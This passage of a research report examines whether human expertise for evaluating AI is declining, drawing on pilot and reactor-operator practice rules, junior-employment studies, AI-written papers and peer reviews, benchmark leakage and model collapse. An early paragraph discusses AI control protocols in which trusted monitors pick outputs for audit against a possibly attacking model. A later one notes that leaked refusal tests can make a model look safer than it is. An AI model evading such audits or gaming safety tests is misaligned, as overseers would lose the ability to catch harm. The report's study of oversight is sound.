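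The test cases should resemble the work staff would face in an outage. That work may be unfamiliar to them if the checker failed because the work had changed.

Ding and colleagues find that automated AI research needs such tests. Developers often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what that person checks, what they can see or how anyone tracks their accuracy. A result that nobody has properly validated can then appear to have human approval.

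The same gap exists in AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. In some control methods, a weaker but trusted model selects suspicious outputs for people to audit, and researchers assume that an audit will reveal any attack. Gan and Gan point out that these methods could become less safe as auditors lose skill, even if the trusted model and the number of audits stay the same. Researchers already create attacks to test these methods and could also use them to test the auditors. The standard would have to be high because a single missed attack may cause harm. Catching 99 percent of attacks without the automated monitor, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, would take 6.3 times the skill in the middle organisation.

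### What regulators require of reactor operators and pilots

US nuclear regulators already require both regular practice and regular tests. *Subpart F—Licenses* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires power reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Operators must also pass an operating test every year and take written examinations. Each year they practise handling specified emergencies, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and can do this on a simulator. Those who perform badly receive extra training.

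*§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires airline pilots to make three take-offs and landings every 90 days, which they can do in a simulator. Those who miss the deadline must make three more under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The rule sets no minimum for flying by hand during the rest of a flight. A separate section requires pilots to repeat certain exercises in a simulator every two years, including slow flight and an instrument departure and arrival under manual control.

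A rule or recommendation about practice works only if someone checks how much people practise. In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots did so. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

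The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two had analysed their data to find out how much pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. Even formal tests did not reliably measure unaided skill. One pilot who tested others for the FAA told the auditors that most turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake. The FAA replied that its new training rule already required more manual flying. The auditors answered that the agency had not explained how it knew the extra practice would be enough.

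*FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft* (2022), a later audit by the same office, found that 22 of the 29 foreign aviation authorities that answered its survey required airlines to have a policy on managing automation. The FAA did not require one, although it was preparing guidance.

That guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022), advises airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. It also recommends testing pilots in unexpected situations, because they may do well on a familiar exercise without having the broader skill. Evaluators who see the same few planted errors in every test could likewise do well without being good at finding other errors.

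The guidance, which is not binding, advises airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, without validated scientific evidence. To justify a quota, an airline would need to know how quickly its pilots' skills fade and how much skill an hour of practice restores. An organisation setting a minimum amount of unaided checking for its AI evaluators would need to know the same about their skills.

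## How future evaluators are trained and how many there are

Rules about practice can keep existing experts skilled, but they do not produce new ones. In many professions, people become experts by doing junior work alongside an experienced colleague. Junior lawyers review documents, junior bankers fill in financial models, and junior programmers fix small bugs. AI can now do much of this work. If employers hire fewer juniors as a result, they could run short of experienced people years later, even if current experts keep their skills.

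### How junior work passes on skill

Some of what juniors learn is tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down. A manual can list the tests to run on a new AI model, but it cannot fully explain which odd answer is worth investigating for another day. A junior tester learns that by watching which answers a good tester pursues.

The economist Enrique Ide (2026) models this kind of learning in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. One of the studies Ide cites, by Emanuel and colleagues, supports the basic premise. It used office closures and later return-to-office rules at a large American company to compare engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with engineers who did not. Younger engineers in the first group got more feedback and later wrote better code.

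People in Ide's model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert runs a team in which novices and machines do the routine tasks. A novice who works for an expert ends up with exactly that expert's skill, so novices compete to work for the best experts by accepting lower wages.

But wages cannot fall below zero, because novices can pay for training only with their labour. They have no savings, and they can't borrow against their future earnings because a lender can't verify or repossess what they have learned. The best experts therefore have more applicants than places, even when they pay novices nothing. Ide suggests that this helps explain why the consulting firm McKinsey accepts only 0.6 percent of applicants, although such firms also select for ability.

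Automation reduces the number of novices an expert needs. Suppose an expert with a skill of 10 trains four novices, while an expert with a skill of 6 has no team because novices' wages are too high for one to be profitable. A machine then starts doing half of the routine work. The first expert now needs only two novices, and the second hires the other two. If each team's output equals its expert's skill, total output rises from 10 to 16. All four novices still have jobs, but two of them now learn from the weaker expert. If novices reach the skill of the expert who trains them, the next generation's average skill is 8 instead of 10.

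Employment statistics would not show a problem in this example, even a generation later, because they do not record who trained whom.

### Why the loss can grow

In Ide's model, the loss accumulates because the novices who learned from weaker experts go on to train others. Let N be the number of routine tasks in each team and I the number that machines do. Each expert who runs a team then trains N − I novices. In the long run, output is multiplied in each generation by

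(N − I)^θ,

where θ is larger if the best experts are much better than the rest. Growth comes from the best experts passing on their skill to more than one person.

Now suppose machines take over Δ more tasks, and do each of them m/h times as productively as novices. After t generations, output relative to what it would have been without the change is

(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θt − (1 − θ)).

The first term is the gain from using better machines. The second term starts above 1 because experts who previously could not afford a team can now run one. It falls over time as the best experts' skills spread more slowly.

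The table uses the values that Ide chose to illustrate the model. Each expert with a team trains 1.7 novices before the change and 1.2 after it, and machines are twice as productive as novices.

| Generations since the change | Output, if output without the change is 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 168 |
| 1 | 141 |
| 2 | 119 |
| 3 | 99.8 |
| 4 | 84 |
| 5 | 70 |

Output still grows after the change, but by about 10 percent per generation instead of 30. Ide's discount rate suggests that a generation is about ten years, so the economy would be better off for almost three decades and worse off after that. With these values, the discounted total of present and future output falls by about 17.5 percent, before counting the extra cost of the machines. If people cared less about the future, the early gains could outweigh the later losses.

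The best experts adopt the machines anyway because they do not receive all the income that their novices would earn later. If novices could borrow, they would pay to keep the most valuable training places. In the model they cannot, and they have only their labour to offer, which the machine has made less valuable.

These numbers rest on the model's assumptions that novices learn everything their mentor knows and that a few experts are far better than the others, so they are not a forecast. If experts differed little, θ would be close to zero, and output could stay higher for a very long time. Ide models skill in production, and an evaluator may learn to find errors in other ways. Still, the model shows that a shortage of skill can develop without any fall in junior employment, so counting junior jobs is not enough to detect one.

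### When automation leads to more training

Automation can also save experts time, which they can use to supervise more people. Suppose an expert has four hours a day and spends one on each of four novices. After automation, a team needs only two novices. The expert can then run two teams and still train four people, unless the machines also need supervision, in which case the expert trains fewer.

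When supervision time adds up across tasks, automation never saves enough of it to increase the number of people trained. For that number to rise, supervision time per team has to fall by more than the time the replaced novices took up, which could happen if small teams are much easier to coordinate. If halving the number of novices per team cut the time per team from four hours to one, the expert could run four teams and train eight people. Ide finds that automation can then speed up the spread of skill. Everyone could learn from the best expert, and the weaker expert would again have no team.

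In the model, automating work that teaches novices nothing does not harm training. Technologies that create new work for novices increase training, provided the best experts hire more people to do it. An expert who supervises fewer people may also teach each of them better. AI could teach some tacit knowledge directly, by giving novices many examples and answering their questions as they work.

In 2025, Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo modelled the relationship between one expert and one apprentice. In Ide's summary of the model, an apprentice can leave once trained, so the expert passes on knowledge gradually to keep the apprentice working. When AI does the entry-level tasks, the expert has less time to benefit from the apprentice's labour and may decide that training is not worthwhile. But if AI also makes expertise more valuable, the apprentice has more reason to stay and finish. Apprenticeship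 survives if the second effect is large enough.

An organisation that tests AI could face the same decision. If AI writes and runs the routine tests, a senior tester gets less help from a trainee, while the trainee may have more to gain from becoming a senior tester. The senior tester might stop taking trainees even though the field needs more people, because other organisations would get much of the benefit of the training. A funder could change this by paying for the trainee's time or the mentor's. Ide's suggested remedies include subsidies for junior jobs with good mentors and public support for training of the kind that hospitals give new doctors.

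Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than an increase in the number of people each expert supervises. That evidence shows where young people are employed, but not whom they learn from. Ide has to rely on studies of other events for the effect of a worse first job. For example, Oyer found in 2006 that economists who sought their first academic job in a weak market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers later. This finding supports the idea that first jobs matter, but it does not show that AI is making them worse.

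### What has happened to entry-level jobs

The best-known evidence that AI reduces entry-level employment comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) compared occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. They reported a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations stayed stable.

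The August 2026 revision of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) uses a simpler comparison and data up to June. It follows a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million employees. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms has fallen by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10 percent in the rest. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The same measure gave a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025, so the shortfall has grown by about four percentage points in a year, rather than the three suggested by the older 16 percent figure.

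The losses are specific to young workers. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them, so juniors who already have a job can keep learning while fewer new ones join them.

Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. It held steady or grew, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see this as their most direct evidence of how AI might be causing the change. They suggest that AI can replace knowledge learned from books more easily than knowledge gained from experience.

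However, they describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. Some differences between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The decline is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys, and much of it disappears when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. The table shows this for firms with records since January 2018, comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed.

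| Occupational differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, college graduates and remote work | −8.0 points |

The last estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero. The effect of education is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may be hurting them because it is good at the kind of work employers hire graduates to do. In the second case, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

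Interest rates are a rival explanation because they rose sharply in 2022, just as generative AI was becoming popular. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that rates affect overall employment but argue that rates do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell more. The table supports this argument, at least on occupations' sensitivity to interest rates.

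### Firms that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) examines whether the firms that use AI are the ones hiring fewer juniors, which comparing occupations does not show. It uses online résumés and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, less than 4 percent of the total but with about 16 percent of the jobs.

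Junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower than at other firms. Senior employment showed no such break. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firms gave almost the same result, which rules out a firm's general decline as the cause. Adopters' advertisements for junior jobs also became less likely to list tasks that AI can do, but their advertisements for senior jobs did not.

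Here too, the cause was mainly slower hiring. At firms that adopted AI, fewer juniors left than before, and slightly more were promoted. The remaining juniors may therefore be moving up at least as fast as in the past.

The fall came surprisingly early, since few firms could have automated much junior work within months of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, but they could not test this directly. If they are right, and firms expected too much of AI, some junior jobs could come back.

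Adopters are also larger than other firms, which might affect the comparison, and many other things changed in 2023. The study found no sign that junior employment at adopters was unusually sensitive to interest rates, which makes interest rates a less likely alternative explanation. But it counts firms whose staff use chatbots without an official plan as non-adopters, so the comparison does not cleanly separate firms that use AI from firms that do not.

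Government records also show a decline. *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. This makes it less likely that the payroll findings are peculiar to ADP's customers.

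### Reasons to doubt that AI is the cause

A similar pattern appeared twice before generative AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used the same kind of government records to study the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath. In industries now exposed to AI, employment of young workers fell relative to older workers and other industries by about 15 percent in the first episode, 18 percent in the second and 16 percent in the recent one.

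So young people's employment in these industries can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. But in the earlier two episodes, exposed industries lost older workers as well as young ones, whereas recently the number of older workers has held up. The recent fall is also unusually large for a period outside a downturn. A separate national survey, with data up to September 2026, shows a relative fall of about 12 percent, but the fall shrinks to 2 percent and becomes statistically uncertain when Meng and Chen weight the data differently. They conclude that young people's access to these jobs has probably weakened, but that the data cannot show whether AI is responsible.

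Studies in Scandinavia suggest a smaller role for AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and working hours. They ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent on either two years after ChatGPT's release, even though most employers in exposed occupations had begun promoting or introducing chatbots. These averages could hide losses among young people, whom the same researchers studied directly in later work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that this later work found AI adoption was not the main reason for the decline in early-career employment in Denmark.

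In Sweden, Lodefalk (2026) found that the fall in job advertisements followed the rise in interest rates more closely than the spread of AI. But the employment gap between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations widened for 22- to 25-year-olds. Swedish law gives the longest-serving employees some protection, so young workers could bear more of any downturn. Some uses of AI may create junior jobs. Meng and Chen cite a study in which firms that adopted the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

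Employment data for recent American graduates as a group do not yet show a clear effect from AI. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reports on a study by Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu of people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Their unemployment rate was 6.3 percent in 2022, 7.8 percent in 2024 and 7.3 percent in summer 2026. Fairlie and Wu found no significant difference in employment trends between these graduates and either older graduates or young people without degrees. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports a lower rate for new graduates but a clearer rise, from 4.0 percent to 5.6 percent over the three years to early 2026.

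Unemployment is a poor measure of training, however. A computer science graduate who becomes a sales assistant is employed but will not learn to find faults in software. EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that the share of recent graduates in jobs that do not usually need a degree has risen only slightly over three years. This small rise makes a large loss of graduate training less likely, though someone can have a graduate job and still learn little about evaluating difficult work.

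Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that American employers have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. Young people who aren't hired miss the same experience whatever the cause, but the cause affects how long the problem will last. Hiring should recover as interest rates fall if high rates were responsible, but it may not if AI was.

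### How long a shortage would take to appear

A fall in junior hiring reduces the number of experts only after a delay. Suppose a profession hires 100 juniors a year, half of them become experts after ten years, and each expert works for another 25. The profession would then have 1,250 experts. The table shows what happens if it permanently hires 20 percent fewer juniors, and if hiring recovers after five years.

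| Years since hiring fell | Experts, if hiring stays lower | Experts, if hiring recovers after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 15 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 1,150 | 1,200 |
| 35 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

A count of experts would show no change for the first ten years. But a five-year slump reduces the number of experts by only 4 percent, and even a permanent fall leaves decades to respond. The profession could avoid the loss completely if 62.5 percent of juniors became experts instead of 50 percent. Employers can change this share, and Hosseini and Lichtinger did find a small rise in promotions.

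The calculation treats all experts as equally good, so it leaves out Ide's concern about who trains them. It also assumes that the need for experts stays the same. If AI doubles the amount of work to check, the profession will be short of experts long before the fall in hiring has any effect.

For now, the number of experienced people in occupations exposed to AI is rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find in the payroll data that employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed two fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent between late 2022 and June 2026. These workers learned their jobs before generative AI, much as the operators Bainbridge described had run their plants by hand before automation. An organisation hiring experienced programmers to check AI's work probably has more of them to choose from today than in 2022.

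### Who counts as an evaluator of AI

None of these employment studies follows people into jobs evaluating AI, because most such jobs are too new and too varied. Evaluators outside government include staff at AI companies, staff at independent testing organisations such as METR, specialists paid to write and grade test questions, and academics who review one another's papers. Adding these groups together would give a misleading total, since someone new to one group has often already been counted in another.

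A rise in the share of new computer science doctorates going to industry would be stronger evidence of fewer independent evaluators, and fewer people to teach the next students, than of fewer people able to evaluate AI. Companies do much of their own testing, so a graduate who joins an AI company can still work as an evaluator. Similarly, when a company's safety researcher moves to an independent testing organisation, the number of evaluators stays the same, but the public gains someone who can criticise the company more freely.

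Training fellowships, which pay people to spend some months on AI safety research with a mentor, can add new evaluators. They also deal with part of the problem in Ide's model, since a donor pays for training that the novice could not afford. The mentors' time then limits how many people can be trained. If 20 mentors each take three fellows a year, the field gains 30 people when half of the fellows go on to evaluate AI, but only six when one in ten does. The number of former fellows still doing the work a few years later is therefore much more informative than the number of places on a fellowship.

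The market for expert graders can grow faster than the supply of experts. When a company needs 50 chemists to judge a model's answers, it can pay chemists who already have jobs to work in their evenings. Higher pay would attract more of them within weeks, but it would not produce more chemists for years, and the hours they spend grading may come from teaching or research. A young chemist who grades answers alone at home also gets little of the contact with experts through which people acquire tacit knowledge. These companies are relying on universities and ordinary employers to keep training experts.

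Some groups of evaluators are growing. OpenAI greatly increased the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment in 2026, partly by moving existing staff. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers have given workers new tasks, including overseeing AI. This probably adds far more overseers than specialist testing organisations could employ. Expertise grows less than the number of overseers, because employees given this task may have had no training for it and may still have all their old work to do.

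Other evaluators remain hard to find. METR struggled to recruit programmers willing to work without AI, and tests such as GPQA needed people with rare knowledge to write and check the questions. More overseers in ordinary workplaces or more general-purpose graders would not help with either problem.

### Peer review as a measured case

Scientific conferences are among the few places that regularly publish counts of both submissions and reviewers. At ICLR, as described earlier, the list of reviewers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while submissions rose by about 60 percent.

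If ICLR asked for the same number of reviews per paper in both years, the average reviewer on the list had at least 20 percent fewer reviews to write. The list grew in the first year that ICLR required a wider group of people to review. Such a rule is useful because it automatically adds reviewers as the number of papers rises.

The number of area chairs, who reconcile the reviews, did not keep up with submissions, so the load on each rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1. An area chair with 40 hours to give would have about 2 hours 50 minutes for each paper, down from about 3 hours 27 minutes. ICLR would have needed 21 percent more area chairs to keep the old load. Gan and Gan found the same pattern at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference.

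This comparison does not show that decisions became worse, because area chairs may have worked longer, and better reviews would have made their job easier. A longer list of reviewers also does not show that reviewing improved, even leaving aside AI-written reviews. Many authors who had to review for the first time may have been students, and a weak or careless review gives the area chair more to sort out.

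A conference can require authors to write reviews, but settling a dispute between three reviewers takes judgement that it cannot mandate. People develop that judgement partly by reviewing papers and seeing how others assessed the same work. The large intake of new reviewers in 2025 could therefore give ICLR more area chairs in a few years, if the newcomers keep reviewing and experienced area chairs, who now have more papers each, still have time to tell them what they missed.

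## How AI-generated text affects the data and knowledge that evaluators rely on

New reviewers learn partly by reading other people's papers and reviews, and AI now writes some of both. AI-generated text could make evaluation less reliable in three ways. Evaluators may pick up errors from unchecked AI-generated text in the literature. Researchers who use human judgements as the correct answers may be relying on judgements that people made with AI. Test questions can also end up in training data, so that a model reproduces the answers instead of working them out.

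### How much scientific writing involves AI

Researchers often can't tell whether AI helped to write a particular paper, but they can estimate how common such help is across thousands of papers, because language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "crucial". In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted words in papers from before ChatGPT and in text produced by a language model, then found the mixture of the two that best matched each month's new papers. They estimate that by September 2024, AI had substantially modified 22.5 percent of the sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7 percent in mathematics abstracts. The method also gives 2.4 percent in computer science for November 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected the papers, so a small part of each estimate is probably error.

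In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues estimated AI use in biomedical abstracts by comparing how often words appeared with how often earlier trends predicted they would. They later estimated that AI helped with at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, a figure that *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) cites.

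The true share was probably more than twice as high. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain why with the word "these". It appeared in 50 percent of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, when earlier trends predicted 33 percent. The gap of 17 points shows that AI had a hand in at least 17 percent of abstracts. But AI could add the word only to abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. If q is the observed share of abstracts with the word and p is the predicted share, then

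share of abstracts with AI help ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p).

For the word "these", the bound is 0.17/0.67, or about 25 percent. The bound is closer to the true share when researchers look for any word from a long list, because almost every AI-assisted text contains at least one.

| Biomedical texts with signs of AI help | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
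| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The difference between 13.5 and 31 percent for 2024 therefore comes from the method, while the rise from 31 to 68 percent comes from wider use of AI. The newer estimates would be too high if scientists have started using words typical of AI text in their own writing, and too low if they have learned to avoid those words.

Studies of other fields, using other methods, find the same trend. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates the AI-generated share at 15.3 percent in 2024 and 26.9 percent in 2025. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which covers papers on the preprint server arXiv, estimates the share of AI-generated content in 2025 at 28.2 percent for review papers and 18.9 percent for other papers. Newcomers to a field often start with review papers, so they may read more AI-written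 text than experts do.

### What AI help does to the literature

Text that AI has modified can still be accurate and original. For example, a scientist may run an experiment, write up the results in Korean and have a model translate them. Such use seems to be common. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI help in 37 percent of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72 percent of those from other countries. Nguyen's economic model measures data quality by the share of text that AI has not modified, so it may overestimate the damage to data quality.

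References to works that do not exist are clearer evidence of harm. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references in four collections of papers to real publications. Some references had always failed to match because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references since language models came into use. They estimate that papers from 2025 in these collections contain 146,932 invented references. By August 2025, about one in 370 references in biomedical journal papers was invented. In a sample of biology preprints later published in journals, 85 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions.

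An evaluator can detect an invented reference by looking it up, but false claims about real papers take much longer to find. Zhao and colleagues did not count such claims.

Complex, polished writing used to be a rough sign of careful research, but AI has made it unreliable. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that among preprints written without AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or conference, while among AI-assisted preprints they were less likely to be. Reviewers therefore have to examine the content more closely. They also have more papers to review, since researchers on arXiv posted about 36 percent more papers after they started using AI.

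However, the same authors began to cite more books and more recent, less famous papers, so AI may have broadened what they read. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that when a paper contained invented references, its real references favoured prominent researchers. Perhaps AI widens the range of literature that authors draw on when they use it carefully and narrows it when they don't, but neither study tested this.

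### AI-written peer reviews

*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026) trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and AI-written imitations of them. The detector flagged almost no ICLR reviews as AI-generated in 2022 and 2023, but flagged 7 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. It also flagged 12 percent of reviews at the journal *Nature Communications* in 2025. ICLR's list of reviewers more than doubled that year, but if these figures are right, the conference gained less human judgement than the increase suggests.

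Detectors give different results for how much of a review AI wrote. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that Pangram Labs' detector classified 15,899 of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews, or 21 percent, as AI-generated. *Sem-Detect* (2026) introduces a second detector and compares it with Pangram's on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers.

| Detector | AI wrote the review | AI refined a person's review | A person wrote the review |
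|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram Labs | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both detectors suggest that AI was used to write or edit more than half of the reviews. Some of these reviewers may have judged the paper themselves and used AI only to tidy up their notes, but others may have submitted an AI's review without reading the paper.

Detectors may also be getting less accurate as models improve. Nguyen cites accuracies of about 95 percent for the best detectors in late 2022 and 74 percent in mid-2024. Suppose a detector is right 74 percent of the time about both human and AI text, and AI wrote 200 of a conference's 1,000 reviews. The detector would flag 148 of the AI reviews but also 208 of the human ones, so the conference could not fairly punish reviewers on that evidence.

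AI-written reviews may still be good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared them with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good, and found the AI reviews better on every measure. The AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to the human reviews of each paper, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the AI misread some equations and tables and had trouble judging which problems mattered most.

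A bigger problem is that AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) tested panels of up to eight models on 1,404 conference submissions. One model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another person's did. But a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as human errors. The panel also missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Conferences ask several people to review each paper so that one can catch what another misses. If several of them consult AI, the conference loses part of this benefit, even when every review is good.

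*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that, in a randomised experiment at the ICML 2026 conference, papers' scores and final decisions were almost the same whether or not reviewers were allowed limited help from AI. However, 22.5 percent of surveyed reviewers who were barred from using AI said they had used it anyway, which made the two groups more alike. The experiment also did not test reviews written entirely by AI.

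### AI in the human judgements used as correct answers

Researchers often measure how well an AI judges by comparing its verdicts with people's. Suppose an AI reviewer agrees with 60 percent of the verdicts people reached themselves and 90 percent of those they got from another AI. If a fifth of the supposedly human verdicts came from AI, measured agreement would be 66 percent, and the AI reviewer would seem closer to human judgement than it is. Mueller's human reviews date from 2021 to 2025, so AI probably wrote some of them. The AI panels might have done even worse against purely human reviews.

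Researchers also pay crowd workers to label data and write examples. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who did a summarising task used a language model for it. The experiment was small, and people have more reason to use AI to write a summary than to tick a box. In a follow-up, AI use fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use it and made copying text harder.

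Human baselines are also unreliable if people secretly use AI while a tester times them, because the tester then underestimates how long the task takes a person working alone.

### Test questions in the training data

AI companies train models on huge amounts of web text, which can include a test's questions and answers. If a model can solve 60 percent of the questions on a test and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of all the questions, it would score 68 percent. A leaked test can therefore seem saturated before models have the ability it was meant to measure.

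Researchers can measure how much leakage inflates scores by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024, a team at the company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, which showed that memorised answers had inflated their original scores. The leading models did about equally well on both sets, so memorisation did not explain their progress.

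Testers can also keep their questions secret, but then outsiders cannot check the answer key. Careful outside checking exposed the wrong answers in *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Leakage can bias safety decisions in either direction. If test questions about making weapons leak, a model may look more dangerous than it is, and its maker may delay the release unnecessarily. If the harmful requests used to test refusals leak, a model may learn to refuse those particular requests and look safer than it is.

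### Model collapse

AI-generated text also becomes training data for new models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that language models get steadily worse when researchers train each one on the output of the last. They called this model collapse. Rare information disappears first. For example, a word that appears once in a text of 30,000 words has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of the same length. If it is absent, a simple model that learns only from that sample cannot produce it.

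Evaluators who use AI to search or summarise a literature are often looking for unusual cases and rare failures, so losing these would matter to them. But developers can keep the original human text when they add AI text, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained this way avoid collapse. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, found the same in experiments that started from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

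| Data used to train each new model | Rare words left after 12 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% |
| All data from earlier generations | 100% |

These figures come from a very simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. A small modern language model kept 59 percent of rare words after ten generations of training on only its own output, starting each generation with knowledge from its original training. Nguyen cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues as evidence that human data only delays collapse, but Le's results support the more hopeful reading.

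Careless filtering can make the problem worse. When Le kept only the text that most resembled a reference sample of human writing, just 2 percent of the rare words remained. A developer who removes odd-looking text to improve quality may also remove rare knowledge.

Old data also lacks the current version of facts that have changed. Le trained models on 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed in each generation, and the models gave more outdated answers when the facts changed faster. People have to find out what is true now and write it down, and they have less reason to do this if they can ask a model instead.

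### How AI advice could shrink shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of this worry. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People learn about both by working on a case. They benefit from solving it, while the general knowledge they produce mostly helps others. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system, and also helps other programmers if they post the explanation online.

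In the model, AI advises people on their particular cases. People then gain less from their own effort, so they put in less and add less to the shared stock of general knowledge. Each person is acting sensibly, and at first their decisions improve.

The stock needs constant renewal because the world changes. Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge, C the precision that people's effort adds in each period, and s the variance that change in the world adds. The next period's stock is

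1 / (s + 1/(X + C)).

Suppose s is 0.1. A stock of 5 stays at 5 as long as people add 5 each period. If AI advice leads them to add only 2, the stock falls to 4.1 after one period and eventually settles at about 3.6. In the full model it falls further, because effort on a particular case achieves less when general knowledge is poor, so people cut their effort again.

Whether this decline stops depends on how much people cut their effort when the reward for extra effort falls, which Acemoglu and colleagues measure with an elasticity, ε. If ε is 4, a 1 percent fall in that reward reduces effort by about 4 percent. When the stock, X, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2).

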